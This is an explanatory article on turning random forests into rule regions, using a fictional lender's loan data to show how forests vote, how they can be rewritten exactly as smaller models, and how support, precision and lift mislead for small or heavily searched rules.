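# Turning random forests into rule regions: describing the whole model, explaining single predictions, and the limits of both

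## Random forests, leaves and rule regions

A random forest is a machine-learning model that predicts by combining many decision trees, often a hundred or more. Analysts use it mainly on tabular data, where each row is a record (a patient, a loan, a court case) and each column is a feature (age, income, district). The statistician Leo Breiman gave the method its present form in *Random Forests* (2001). *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) lists healthcare, law, finance and security among the fields that have adopted it.

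Random forests predict well but are hard to interpret, even though each tree amounts to a list of if-then rules. Each rule covers a box in the space of possible inputs. A natural way to explain a forest is to extract these rules, keep the most useful ones and show them to the people who rely on the predictions or have to answer for them. However, a forest combines its rules by voting, and the result may not resemble any single rule.

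### A tree cuts the inputs into boxes

A fictitious lender has 200 past loans, 50 of which ended in default. The lender knows two features of each borrower, the debt ratio D (debt payments as a percentage of income) and the yearly income I (in thousands). The table gives the number of loans in each band and, after the slash, the number of defaults. A band such as 30–40 excludes 30 and includes 40.

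| | D up to 30 | D 30–40 | D 40–50 | D over 50 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I at most 30 | 20/1 | 10/4 | 10/7 | 10/9 | 50/21 |
| I 30–35 | 15/1 | 10/4 | 10/4 | 10/8 | 45/17 |
| I over 35 | 60/4 | 20/3 | 15/3 | 10/2 | 105/12 |
| All | 95/6 | 40/11 | 35/14 | 30/19 | 200/50 |

A decision tree is a branching sequence of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one feature with one threshold. A case starts at the first test, the root, and follows the answers to an end point, or leaf, which holds a prediction. Tree 1 in the example has two tests and three leaves. It first tests whether a loan's D is over 40. If not, it predicts repayment. If so, it tests whether I is at most 30. If it is, the tree predicts default; otherwise, it predicts repayment.

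Joining all the tests on the path from the root to a leaf gives a leaf rule. Only one leaf of Tree 1 predicts default, and its rule, R1, is "if D is over 40 and I is at most 30, predict default". On a chart of D against I, the loans that satisfy R1 fall in a rectangle, which is the rule region of R1. With more features, a rule region is a higher-dimensional box. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) defines this box as one interval per feature, using the feature's full range if the path never tests it. The boxes of one tree never overlap and together fill the whole input space, so every case lands in exactly one leaf.

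The sides of a box run parallel to the feature axes because each test uses only one feature. *Wilcoxon Random Forests for Robust Distributional Prediction* (2026) notes that this holds regardless of how the tree chooses its splits. A tree must therefore approximate a slanted boundary, such as "D exceeds I", with a staircase of small boxes. Breiman also tried forests that split on random weighted sums of several features. The leaves of those trees have slanted sides, so their rules are not boxes in the original features.

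A tree that predicts a number works the same way, except that each leaf holds an average. *Tree-Based Methods* (Liao, 2019) reproduces a textbook example with three boxes, which predicts baseball players' salaries from their years in the major leagues and their hits in the previous season. The predicted salary is $165,174 for players with under 4.5 years, regardless of hits. For the rest, it is $402,834 for those with fewer than 117.5 hits and $845,346 for the others.

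The standard algorithm, CART (classification and regression trees), chooses each split by trying every possible threshold on every feature and taking the one that most reduces the impurity of the groups. For two classes, a common measure of impurity is the Gini index, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of defaults in a group. It is 0 when all loans in the group end alike and 0.5 when half of them default. The 200 loans together have p = 0.25 and an impurity of 0.375. A split at D = 40 leaves 135 loans with 17 defaults on one side and 65 loans with 33 defaults on the other. Their impurity, weighted by group size, is 0.311, a reduction of 0.064. A split at D = 30 reduces impurity by 0.063, one at D = 50 by 0.052, and the better of the two income thresholds by only 0.041, so CART would split at D = 40 first. It then repeats the search inside each group, without checking whether a worse split now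 would allow a much better one later, and stops when a group is pure or too small to divide.

### From one tree to a forest

Near-ties like the one between 30 and 40 are common, and they are the main weakness of single trees. With a few different loans in the data, the tree would split first at 30, and every later split could then change too. In his 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman reported that removing a random 2–3% of the training records could produce quite a different tree with almost the same error on new data. Part of what a person learns from such a tree is therefore due to chance in which records were sampled.

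A random forest uses this instability by growing many trees and adding randomness in two places so that the trees differ. First, each tree learns from its own bootstrap sample. The algorithm draws as many records as the training data holds, with replacement, so some records appear several times and others not at all. The chance that a particular loan never appears in a bootstrap sample of 200 is (199/200)^200, or about 37%, which fits Breiman's remark that each sample leaves out about one-third of the records. Second, the algorithm considers only a few randomly chosen features at every split, which prevents one strong feature from being the first split in every tree. For classification, the recommended number in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, is the square root of the number of features, or five out of 25.

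Why difference helps shows up in a formula from O'Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*. For a forest of B trees that averages its trees' predictions, the variance of the forecast for a given case is

$$\frac{1}{B}\,\sigma^2 + \frac{B-1}{B}\,C,$$

where σ² is the variance of one tree's prediction and C is the covariance between the predictions of two trees. Suppose σ² is 1 and C is 0.3. Ten trees bring the variance down to 0.37, a hundred to 0.307 and five hundred to 0.301. More trees wear away the first term, but the second stays, since all the trees learn from the same data and tend to find similar splits. Lowering C is the job of the random feature choice. Breiman's own bound for classification has the same moral: a forest's error is low when its trees are individually strong and weakly correlated.

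A forest can be much more accurate than a single tree, but the gain is not always large enough to justify a model that is harder to interpret. On a German credit data set of 1,000 borrowers, Breiman estimated the error of the individual trees at 33.3% and measured 24.4% for the forest. Because the forest's trees are weakened on purpose, a fairer comparison is with a single CART tree built to be used alone. The *Two Cultures* essay makes this comparison on other data sets. The forest cut the error from 12.4% to 3.4% on handwritten-letter recognition, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes data set.

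### Voting, and the shape it produces

A random forest combines its trees' predictions into one. In hard voting, Breiman's method, each tree votes for one class and the forest predicts the class with the most votes. In soft voting, which scikit-learn uses, each tree gives a probability for each class, normally that class's share of the training records in the leaf, and the forest averages these probabilities. The two methods can disagree. If three trees give probabilities of default of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, hard voting predicts repayment by two votes to one, while soft voting predicts default because the average is 0.57. When every leaf is pure, all the probabilities are 0 or 1 and the average equals the share of votes, so the difference matters most for forests with larger, mixed leaves.

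The lender's forest uses hard voting and has three trees. Trees 1 and 2 test D and then, if D is over the threshold, I. Tree 3 tests only D. Their rules for default are:

- R1 (Tree 1): D over 40 and I at most 30.
- R2 (Tree 2): D over 30 and I at most 35.
- R3 (Tree 3): D over 50.

Every other leaf predicts repayment. Counting how many trees vote for default in each cell of the loan table gives this:

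| Default votes | D up to 30 | D 30–40 | D 40–50 | D over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I at most 30 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| I 30–35 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| I over 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The forest predicts default where the count is two or three. Those cells form an upside-down L, made up of D over 40 with I at most 30 and D over 50 with I at most 35. No single tree contains this region. It holds 30 loans, 24 of which defaulted. Including the defaults it misses, the forest gets 32 of the 200 loans wrong, fewer than Tree 1 (38), Tree 2 (38) or Tree 3 (42).

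No single box matches that region. If two points lie in a box, so does any point that takes its debt ratio from one and its income from the other. The forest predicts default for a borrower with D 45 and I 25, and for one with D 55 and I 33. Any box that contains both must also contain a borrower with D 45 and I 33, for whom only Tree 2 votes default and the forest predicts repayment. The smallest box around the L (D over 40, I at most 35) therefore includes ten loans for which the forest predicts repayment. The largest boxes inside the L, R1 and its counterpart with D over 50 and I at most 35, each cover only 20 of its 30 loans. An exact description needs at least two boxes, even for this forest of three tiny trees on two features.

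### Why one tree is readable and 500 are not

Breiman graded single trees A+ for interpretability and forests F, with the grades nearly reversed for prediction: A+ for forests, B for trees. The A+ came partly from experience. In the late 1970s Breiman showed a large tree to an audience of Colorado judges, as part of a study of delays in criminal cases. One of the splits separated a district with longer delays, and on the way out one judge told another that the people there had been dragging their feet. The judges needed no training to read the tree. (Whether the split justified the inference is another matter, since it recorded longer delays in that district and nothing about their cause.)

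A forest offers no such picture. The scikit-learn default is 100 trees, and 500 is common. The trees are usually deep because Breiman left them unpruned and most users do the same. If each of 500 trees has 100 leaves, the forest contains 50,000 leaf rules, many of them near-duplicates with slightly different thresholds. A list of these rules would still not be a list of the forest's decisions, because each decision depends on the combination of leaves an input reaches, one per tree. Zhao and colleagues count the possible combinations for a small loan-eligibility model of three boosted trees (a related kind of ensemble, in which each tree is grown to correct the ones before it). The trees have three, four and two leaves, which gives 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations. Each combination is the overlap of three boxes, which is also a box, and the model gives one constant prediction inside it. For 500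 trees with 100 leaves each, the product is 100⁵⁰⁰. Most combinations are empty because their conditions contradict each other, but far too many remain to read. Haddouchi and Berrado (2024), in *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models*, note that the procedure that builds a forest is easy to understand but the resulting model is a black box.

Reading one tree and ignoring the others brings back the instability. Mairhöfer, Szymczak and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Point Prediction* that conclusions drawn from a single tree about which variables matter may depend on the particular sample. In the lender's case, someone who read only Tree 3 would conclude that income plays no part. Feature importance scores for the whole forest avoid that error, but they give no thresholds or combinations of features, and nobody could use them to work out a prediction.

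A random forest can be explained globally or locally, depending on the question. A regulator or a model's developer wants to know how the forest behaves in general, such as which loan applicants it refuses and on what grounds. They need a global explanation, which describes the whole prediction function. An applicant who wants to know why their own loan was refused needs a local, or single-case, explanation. Haddouchi and Berrado, who reviewed 59 papers on interpreting forests, treat this distinction as one of the basic divisions of the field. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Interpreting Random Forests*.

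Explaining a single prediction looks much easier at first. Each applicant lands in only one leaf per tree, so at most 500 of the 50,000 rules are relevant. Applicant A has a debt ratio of 55 and an income of 25, satisfies R1, R2 and R3, and gets three votes for default. Each of these rules correctly explains some of the votes against A. Applicant B has the same debt ratio but an income of 33, satisfies only R2 and R3, and gets two of the three votes.

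The forest gives the same answer for A and B, but a description that fits one may not fit the other. Suppose the lender publishes R1 as its summary of the forest. R1 is short, 16 of the 20 past loans it covers defaulted, and it also works as a reason for refusing A. But B's income is above 30, so the lender would refuse B even though the published rule does not apply to B.

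## Rewriting a forest as rules without changing its predictions

R1 is only one of the leaf rules in the lender's forest, so it does not summarize the whole forest. The complete set of leaf rules gives the forest's prediction for every possible input, and anyone with access to the trained trees can write it out mechanically. But the set is large, so most work on exact rewriting tries to make it smaller.

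### From paths to rules

The extraction takes one tree at a time and one leaf at a time:

1. Start at the root with no restrictions, so that every numerical feature may lie anywhere from −∞ to ∞.
2. At each test on the way to the leaf, tighten one bound. "D over 40" raises the lower bound of D to 40, unless it is already higher. "D at most 50" lowers the upper bound to 50, unless it is already lower.
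3. At the leaf, write down every bound that has moved, together with the leaf's vote or its class probabilities.

Deep trees often test the same feature several times on one path, and step 2 merges those tests into a single interval. A path through "D over 30", "I at most 35", "D over 40" and "D at most 50" becomes the rule "D over 40 and at most 50, and I at most 35". The finished rule has at most two bounds per feature, however long the path is.

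Rules must treat records that lie exactly on a threshold the same way the forest does. The trees in *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) test whether a value is at most the threshold, while those in *Compilation-Based Explainability of Tree Ensembles* (Murtovi, 2025) test whether it is below. A loan with a D of exactly 40 and an I of 25 satisfies R2 but not R1, so it gets one default vote. If R1 were written as "D at least 40", the loan would get two default votes and the forest's answer would flip. Rounding a threshold of 40.37 to 40 for display causes the same kind of error.

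Categories need an extra translation step because many tree programs accept only numbers. Analysts therefore replace a category with several yes-or-no columns, a method called one-hot encoding. If the lender had recorded each loan's purpose as car, home or business, the forest would see three columns, exactly one of which is 1. A path might then contain "car is 0" and "home is 0", which is easier to read as "the purpose is business". To translate a path, the extraction starts with all three categories, removes the named category for each "is 0" condition, and keeps only the named category for an "is 1" condition. In *Free Lunch in the Forest*, Emine, Forel and colleagues (2024) build the requirement that exactly one column is 1 into a program that checks whether two forests always agree. Without it, the program could report a disagreement about a loan that is for both a car and a home. The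 translation is exact only if every input has exactly one category. Some encoders write 0 in all the columns for a category that was absent from the training data, and "car is 0" and "home is 0" would then cover more than business loans.

### The forest as a sum over its leaves

Any input matches exactly one rule of each tree. A tree's prediction is therefore the sum of its rules, as Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, put it: the one that matches contributes its value and the others contribute 0. A forest of B trees averages these sums:

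$$F(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{t=1}^{B}\sum_{\ell \in L_t} v_{t\ell}\,\mathbf{1}[x \in R_{t\ell}]$$

Here L_t is the set of leaves of tree t, R_{tℓ} is the box of leaf ℓ, and v_{tℓ} is the leaf's value. The indicator **1**[·] equals 1 if the input x lies in the box and 0 otherwise. With hard voting, v is 1 for a leaf that predicts default and 0 for one that predicts repayment, and the forest predicts default when F is over one half. With soft voting, v is the leaf's probability of default. If there are more than two classes, v is a list with one number per class, and the forest predicts the class with the highest average.

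The lender's three trees have eight leaves. The last column below gives the share of past loans in each box that ended in default. (For simplicity it uses all 200 loans, whereas a real forest would use each tree's own bootstrap sample.)

| Tree | Leaf rule | Vote for default | Share of defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D at most 40 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 1 | D over 40, I at most 30 (R1) | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 | D over 40, I over 30 | 0 | 0.38 |
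| 2 | D at most 30 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 2 | D over 30, I at most 35 (R2) | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | D over 30, I over 35 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 3 | D at most 50 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 3 | D over 50 (R3) | 1 | 0.63 |

Applicant B, with a D of 55 and an I of 33, matches the third rule, R2 and R3. Their average vote is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67, so the forest predicts default. Under soft voting the average would be (0.38 + 0.60 + 0.63)/3 = 0.54, which also predicts default, but by a much smaller margin. Summing the rules' 0/1 votes for one input from each cell of the earlier vote table reproduces all 12 counts. No vote changes inside a cell, so the eight rules and the forest agree everywhere.

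With hard voting, the lender can also delete the five rules whose value is 0. F is then the number of matches among R1, R2 and R3, divided by three. The lender can't do this with soft voting, because even the safest leaf adds 0.06 to the sum.

The same formula describes boosted trees, except that their leaves hold positive or negative scores and the model adds these instead of averaging. In one of Murtovi's examples, an input collects 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2 from three trees, for a total of 0.3. The logistic function turns this total into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−0.3)) ≈ 0.57, which is over one half whenever the total is over 0. A boosted leaf therefore does not predict a class by itself. A rule such as "if D is over 40, add 0.4" has to be read together with the other scores, and one large score can outweigh several small ones of the opposite sign. With more than two classes, the model has a separate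 group of trees for each class and picks the class with the highest total. AdaBoost, an older boosting method, is in between because each tree votes for a class, but some votes count more than others.

### Why the exact list is unreadable

The list of leaf rules is exact for a forest of any size, but the 500-tree forest in the earlier example had 50,000 rules. To use the list for one input, a reader would have to find the 500 matching rules and add up their values.

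One way to avoid the adding is to overlay the boundaries of all the trees. This cuts the input space into a grid of cells, inside each of which the forest's prediction is constant. If feature j has h_j different thresholds across the whole forest, the number of cells is

$$\prod_j (h_j + 1),$$

as Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, write it. The lender's forest has three thresholds for D and two for I, hence 4 × 3 = 12 cells. With ten features and 50 thresholds each, there are 51¹⁰ cells, or about 10¹⁷. A million training records would leave nearly all of them empty, but an exact description has to be right in the empty ones too.

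### Shrinking the forest exactly

Many neighbouring cells have the same predicted class, so an exact description can often be shorter than the grid. How much shorter depends partly on whether the description must preserve only the class or also the trees' votes.

Vidal and colleagues look for the smallest decision tree that predicts the same class as the forest in every cell, which they call a born-again tree. Their algorithm works on boxes made of neighbouring cells. If all the cells in a box have the same class, the box needs no split. Otherwise the algorithm tries splitting the box at the forest's thresholds, solves the two parts in the same way, and keeps the split that gives the smallest tree. It stores the solution for each box because different sequences of splits can produce the same box.

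For the lender, the smallest equivalent tree has five leaves. It first tests whether D is over 50. If so, it predicts default when I is at most 35 and repayment otherwise. If not, it predicts default only when D is over 40 and I is at most 30. No smaller tree works, because the default region needs two boxes and the repayment region needs three. Any box containing two of the borrowers at (D, I) = (35, 20), (45, 33) and (55, 40) also contains a point where the forest predicts default. The tree omits the threshold at D = 30, since no predicted class changes there. It also omits the vote counts, so applicants A and B, with three votes and two, fall in the same leaf.

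Real forests do not always shrink like this. Vidal and colleagues built forests of ten trees, each at most three tests deep, on six data sets. The forests had 51 leaves on average, while the equivalent single trees with the fewest possible leaves had 227. These single trees ranged from 12 leaves on one data set to 890 on a breast cancer data set, where the forest had 61. Even in the 890-leaf tree, a reader can follow any single decision along one path. Finding the smallest trees took between a hundredth of a second and 23 minutes, and the time grows exponentially with the number of features. These conditions were favourable, because the experiment first sorted continuous features into ten levels, which keeps the grid small. A faster variant that does not guarantee the smallest tree took 0.28 seconds on average and produced trees with about 20% more leaves.

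A decision diagram saves space by letting branches rejoin, so identical subtrees appear only once. Murtovi's program builds one by going through the trees in sequence. It follows the first tree to a leaf, records the vote, and continues at the root of the next tree with the bounds collected so far, which settle many later tests. For a loan with D at most 40, Tree 1 votes for repayment, and the bounds guarantee that Tree 3 will too. Two of the three votes are then certain, so the program can stop without checking Tree 2.

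Murtovi tested this on 19 forests of 15 to 100 trees, each at most four tests deep, and 16 of them took less than 35 seconds. The resulting sizes varied widely. One forest with 100 trees and 1,364 nodes (tests and leaves) was reduced to a single test with two outcomes, while another with 15 trees and 465 nodes grew to 11 million nodes. The born-again algorithm ran out of memory on 13 of the 19. Keeping the vote counts makes the diagrams larger still. In an earlier version of the method, the diagram with counts was at least ten times as large as the one with classes for nine of the forests, and 141 times as large for one. A computer can still use diagrams of this size, for instance to work out which of an applicant's features settle the prediction, but they are too large for people to read.

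Emine and colleagues keep a subset of the original trees and give them new weights. Their program, FIPE, first finds a small set of weighted trees that reproduces the forest's classes on a limited set of inputs. It then searches the whole input space for an input on which the two models disagree. If it finds one, it adds it to those inputs and chooses the weights again. If the search proves that none exists, the smaller forest predicts the same class as the original for every input. The procedure always ends because there are finitely many cells.

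FIPE could not remove any trees from the lender's forest, because the default region has edges at D = 40, D = 50 and I = 35, and each of these thresholds occurs in only one tree. Larger forests contain more redundancy, especially if their trees are tiny. Among random forests of 200 trees, averaged over 11 data sets, FIPE kept 20% of the trees when each had a single test, but 59% when they were up to three tests deep. Most users grow much deeper trees, so they should probably expect less pruning. On one data set, FIPE ran for almost two and a half hours and kept all 50 trees. It preserves the predicted class for every input but not the vote shares, because it changes the trees' weights.

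McTavish and colleagues preserve the probabilities as well. They call two trees decision equivalent if they give the same prediction for every possible input, even if their tests differ. Their method keeps one tree from each equivalent group, gives it the group's combined weight, and replaces it with its smallest equivalent form. These reductions are possible because the standard algorithm often makes splits that do not affect the vote. For example, it could split Tree 1's leaf for D at most 40 again at D = 30. The default shares on the two sides would be 6% and 28%, which lowers impurity, but both sides would still vote for repayment, so a smaller tree can omit the split.

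This method works only if the leaves hold votes. With soft voting, leaves of 6% and 28% make different predictions, so the split between them has to stay. The method therefore suits Breiman's forests but not scikit-learn's. McTavish and colleagues tested it on AdaBoost models with 100 trees of depth three. Between 73% and 85% of the leaves remained on eight of the 12 data sets, and the full range was 20% to 100%. Each run took under a second. They did not report results for random forests. Finding the smallest form of a tree becomes very slow when the tree is deep.

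### Where a rewrite stops being exact

Shorter descriptions usually require dropping a rule, dropping a condition or relabelling a leaf, any of which can change the forest's predictions. The table lists some edits to the lender's rules and counts their effects on the 200 past loans. In every case, a prediction of default still requires two default votes.

| Edit | Loans whose vote count changes | Loans whose predicted class changes |
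|---|---|---|
| Drop the five rules that predict repayment | 0 | 0 |
| Drop "D over 30" from R2 | 35 | 0 |
| Drop R1 | 20 | 10 |
| Drop "I at most 30" from R1 | 45 | 20 |
| Relabel Tree 3's leaf for D over 50 as repayment | 30 | 10 |

Shortening R2 gives low-income borrowers with D at most 30 an extra default vote, but it is their only default vote, so their predicted class stays the same. The edit is exact in the sense that it preserves the class in all 12 cells. Dropping the income condition from R1 looks equally harmless but flips 20 predictions. Telling the two edits apart requires checking every cell or running an equivalent search, such as FIPE's. Rounding leaf probabilities to votes is also a form of relabelling. It doesn't change the lender's predictions, but it would change the prediction in the earlier case of three trees with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4.

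Without such a check, the number of rules can be cut much further. Liu and colleagues started from 500 boosted trees with 32,000 rules, which predict household income from US survey data. Their method chose ten rules, shortened many of them and gave them new weights. The ten rules explained 50% of the variation in income among people outside the training data, compared with 55% for the full ensemble and 28% for a single small tree. Tools that choose a short rule set from a forest, such as inTrees, similarly trade accuracy for fewer rules.

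Exact methods often end with an approximate step. Vidal and colleagues remove every split in a born-again tree that has no training records on one side. In the trees they built for minimum depth, this cut the average number of leaves from 567 to 33. Average accuracy on new records barely changed, from 80.4% to 80.3%, but accuracy fell on the breast cancer data and rose on a diabetes data set, so some predictions must have changed. Murtovi tried a shortcut that stops counting votes once it reaches a position from which the same class always won in the training data. This made compilation about 50 times faster and reduced accuracy by 0.8% on average.

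*PINE* (Yajima and Matsui, 2026) prunes trees as FIPE does, but requires the pruned ensemble to agree with the original only on plausible inputs. A simple probability model scores how unusual each input is, and inputs that score below a cut-off form the plausible region. The cut-off is set on held-out records so that a new record falls inside the region with a probability of at least, say, 95%. Inside the region, the two ensembles provably agree. In a two-feature demonstration with 30 trees, FIPE kept 11 and PINE kept four. The 95% holds only if future records come from the same population as past ones. If the lender started to accept a new kind of borrower, many more applications could fall outside the region, where the two ensembles may disagree.

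## Measuring rules by support, precision and lift

A short description of a forest has to leave out most of its rules, so analysts choose which ones to keep by measuring each rule on past records. They count the records the rule covers (support), calculate how often those records have the outcome it predicts (precision), and compare that rate with the outcome's rate among all records (lift).

### Three measures from shopping data

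The measures come from retailing. *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases* (Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami, 1993) described a program that searches supermarket sales for rules such as "customers who buy bread and butter also buy milk". Each rule was measured by its support, how common the combination is, and its confidence, the share of purchases with bread and butter that also include milk. Confidence is also called precision. Analysts later added lift, which compares the precision with the share of all purchases that include milk.

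A leaf rule has the same form, with conditions on features instead of groceries and a predicted class instead of milk. Suppose there are n records, K of which have the outcome, and a rule region holds n_R records, k_R of which have it. Then

$$\text{support}=\frac{n_R}{n},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{k_R}{n_R},\qquad \text{lift}=\frac{k_R/n_R}{K/n}.$$

The lender has 200 past loans and 50 defaults, so the base rate K/n is 25%.

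| Region | Loans | Defaults | Support | Precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: D over 40, I at most 30 | 20 | 16 | 10% | 80% | 3.2 |
| R2: D over 30, I at most 35 | 60 | 36 | 30% | 60% | 2.4 |
| R3: D over 50 | 30 | 19 | 15% | 63% | 2.53 |
| Loans that satisfy at least one rule | 70 | 38 | 35% | 54% | 2.17 |
| Loans for which the forest predicts default | 30 | 24 | 15% | 80% | 3.2 |

The lift of R1 means that borrowers in its region defaulted 3.2 times as often as borrowers in general.

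The supports of the three rules sum to 55%, but together the rules cover only 35% of the loans, because boxes from different trees can overlap. Ten loans satisfy all three rules, 20 satisfy two and 40 satisfy one, so the sum counts some loans two or three times. Adding up the rules' defaults gives 71, although only 50 loans defaulted. Supports do add up within one tree, because its boxes don't overlap. For example, Tree 1's three leaves hold 67.5%, 10% and 22.5% of the loans, which sum to 100%. To find how much a set of rules from several trees covers, an analyst has to count the records that satisfy at least one of them.

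### Several meanings of "support"

Agrawal and colleagues counted only the purchases that satisfied the conditions and had the outcome. By their definition, R1 has a support of 8% (16 of 200 loans), which is its support in the table above multiplied by its precision. Other authors ignore the outcome. Deng (2014), in *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees*, calls the share of records that satisfy a leaf rule's conditions its frequency, but uses "support" for the same share when discussing association rules. Obregon (2026), in *RCProb*, calls this share coverage and uses "support" for the number of records.

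Some papers calculate these measures without counting records. Boström, Gurung and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Random Forest Predictions with Association Rules*, compared several ways of turning a forest into data for rule mining. The simplest treats every leaf as one item of data, made up of the conditions on its path and its predicted class. In the lender's forest of eight leaves, R1, R2 and R3 would then each have a support of 12.5%, although they cover 20, 60 and 30 loans. Each would also have a confidence of 100%, because confidence here measures agreement with the leaf's own prediction, not with what happened to the borrowers. Boström and colleagues warn that these figures are not directly connected to the share of training records a rule covers.

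| Source | Term | What it counts | Value for R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | support | loans that satisfy the rule and defaulted | 8% |
| Deng | frequency | loans that satisfy the rule | 10% |
| Obregon | coverage | loans that satisfy the rule | 10% |
| Obregon | support | number of loans that satisfy the rule | 20 |
| Boström and colleagues, one item per leaf | support | leaves with these conditions and this class | 12.5% |

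A threshold of 9% would keep R1 under Deng's definition but drop it under that of Agrawal and colleagues, so copying a threshold from one paper into another program can change which rules are kept.

### What each measure leaves out

A rule can have high support and still be useless, because support doesn't depend on the outcome. Precision does, but it isn't adjusted for the base rate. The rule "predict repayment for everyone" has a precision of 75%, higher than that of R2 or R3, only because most borrowers repay. Hahsler and Hornik (2008), in *New Probabilistic Interest Measures for Association Rules*, found this effect throughout a month of grocery shop sales. The more common the outcome item was, the higher the confidence of rules that predicted it, even when the items were unrelated.

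Lift corrects for the base rate, so "predict repayment for everyone" has a lift of exactly 1. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so the maximum lift is 1 divided by the base rate, or 4 for default and 1.33 for repayment. Tree 2's rule "D at most 30, predict repayment" is right for 89 of 95 loans, yet its lift is only 1.25. Ranking all eight leaf rules by lift would put every repayment rule below every default rule. When an outcome is rare, a rule can have a high lift and still usually be wrong. If 1% of loans defaulted, a rule that predicted default with a lift of 10 would be wrong about nine out of ten borrowers it covered. Lift should therefore be reported with precision or the base rate. Boström and colleagues preferred confidence to lift because they wanted rules that agreed with the forest's predictions.

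Large regions also have a lower maximum lift. R2 covers 60 loans and only 50 loans defaulted, so even if it caught every default, its precision could not exceed 83% and its lift could not exceed 3.33. In general, lift is at most 1 divided by the support. Only a region with no more records than there are outcomes can reach 100% precision, and with it the highest possible lift. Smaller regions need fewer records with the outcome to do so.

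Support, precision and lift don't take the forest's vote into account. R2 covers 60 loans, but the forest predicts default for only 30 of them. A rule's fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the forest, has to be counted separately.

### Small regions

Suppose one leaf in a deeper forest holds three loans, all of which defaulted. Its lift is 4, the highest possible, so a ranking by lift would put it above R1, which has a lift of 3.2 based on 20 loans. Deep forests produce many such leaves. If a tree keeps splitting until each leaf is pure, every leaf that predicts default has a lift of 4 on the tree's training records, whether it holds three loans or 30.

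Many of these leaves would appear even if neither feature predicted default. Each loan would then default with a probability of 25%, and three loans would all default with a probability of 0.25³, or 1 in 64. Among 10,000 independent three-loan leaves, about 156 would have a lift of 4 by chance. High lift arises by chance far less often in groups of 20 loans. Among 10,000 independent groups of that size, the probability that any has 16 or more defaults is about 1 in 260. Real leaves overlap rather than being independent, and the tree-growing algorithm looks for pure groups, so a real forest could have more leaves with high lift by chance than this calculation suggests.

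Hahsler and Hornik ran a test of this kind on grocery data with 9,835 purchases in 169 product categories. They simulated a shop in which each product sold as often as in the real one but customers chose products independently, so every association was due to chance. The highest lifts came from pairs of rare products that were bought together once. Even when they kept only pairs that appeared in more than 0.1% of purchases, 50 rules had a lift above 2. In both the simulated and the real data, the rules with the highest lift always had support close to the cut-off, so moving the cut-off slightly would change the list of top rules.

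### Why a search inflates the figures

Even a reliable measure gives figures that are too high when it is used to pick the best of many rules. Suppose ten rules each cover 20 loans, and the true default rate in every region is 60%. By luck, some regions will have more than 12 defaults in a sample and some fewer. If the samples are independent, the best of the ten will have an average precision of about 76%, and the best of a hundred about 86%. On new loans, the winner's precision will fall back to around 60%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

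*Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms* (Jensen and Cohen, 2000) traced three known faults of learning algorithms to this mechanism: choosing the wrong feature, overfitting, and getting worse results from a longer search. A rule from a forest is selected this way at least twice. The tree algorithm picks the best threshold at each split, and the analyst then picks the best of perhaps 50,000 leaf rules. The training figures for R1 are therefore probably too high. Its 80% is the highest of the three rules and comes from a leaf that Tree 1 produced by searching for a good split.

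### Remedies

The oldest remedy is to require a minimum support. Agrawal and colleagues introduced it partly for statistical reasons and partly because a shop has little use for a pattern that involves only a few customers. Deng removes rules below a minimum frequency, such as 1%, before building a short rule list. For the lender's 200 loans, 1% is two loans, so the rule from the three-loan leaf would be kept. A percentage that works for a million records can be far too low for 200, so it is safer to set a minimum number of records.

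Deng also warns that a leaf's outcome may be unreliable because each tree learns from only part of the training data. To address this, inTrees keeps the leaf's conditions and recomputes its outcome on all the training records.

Smoothing makes the precision of small rules less extreme by adding imaginary records. The Laplace correction adds one record with the outcome and one without, which gives a precision of (k + 1)/(n + 2) for two classes. The three-loan leaf drops from 100% to 80%, and its lift from 4 to 3.2. It still ranks above R1, whose lift drops from 3.2 to 3.09. The Laplace correction pulls every rule towards 50%, twice the lender's base rate, so even a region with no loans would get a lift of 2. The m-estimate adds m records with the same default rate as the data, which gives a precision of (k + 0.25m)/(n + m) here. With m = 2, R1 ranks above the small leaf.

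| Rule | Defaults | Lift | Lift after Laplace | Lift after m-estimate, m = 2 | 95% interval for precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-loan leaf | 3 of 3 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 44–100% |
| R1 | 16 of 20 | 3.2 | 3.09 | 3.0 | 58–92% |
| R2 | 36 of 60 | 2.4 | 2.39 | 2.35 | 47–71% |
| R3 | 19 of 30 | 2.53 | 2.5 | 2.44 | 46–78% |

The last column gives Wilson intervals, a standard way to show how precisely a sample estimates a rate. The interval for the three-loan leaf is so wide that it contains the whole interval for R1. Like smoothing, though, the intervals account for sample size but not for how many rules were tried. R1's interval would be the same if the lender had tried a thousand rules to find it. Možina, Demšar and colleagues, in *Why Is Rule Learning Optimistic and How to Correct It*, showed that the m-estimate only partly removes the optimism that comes from comparing many rules.

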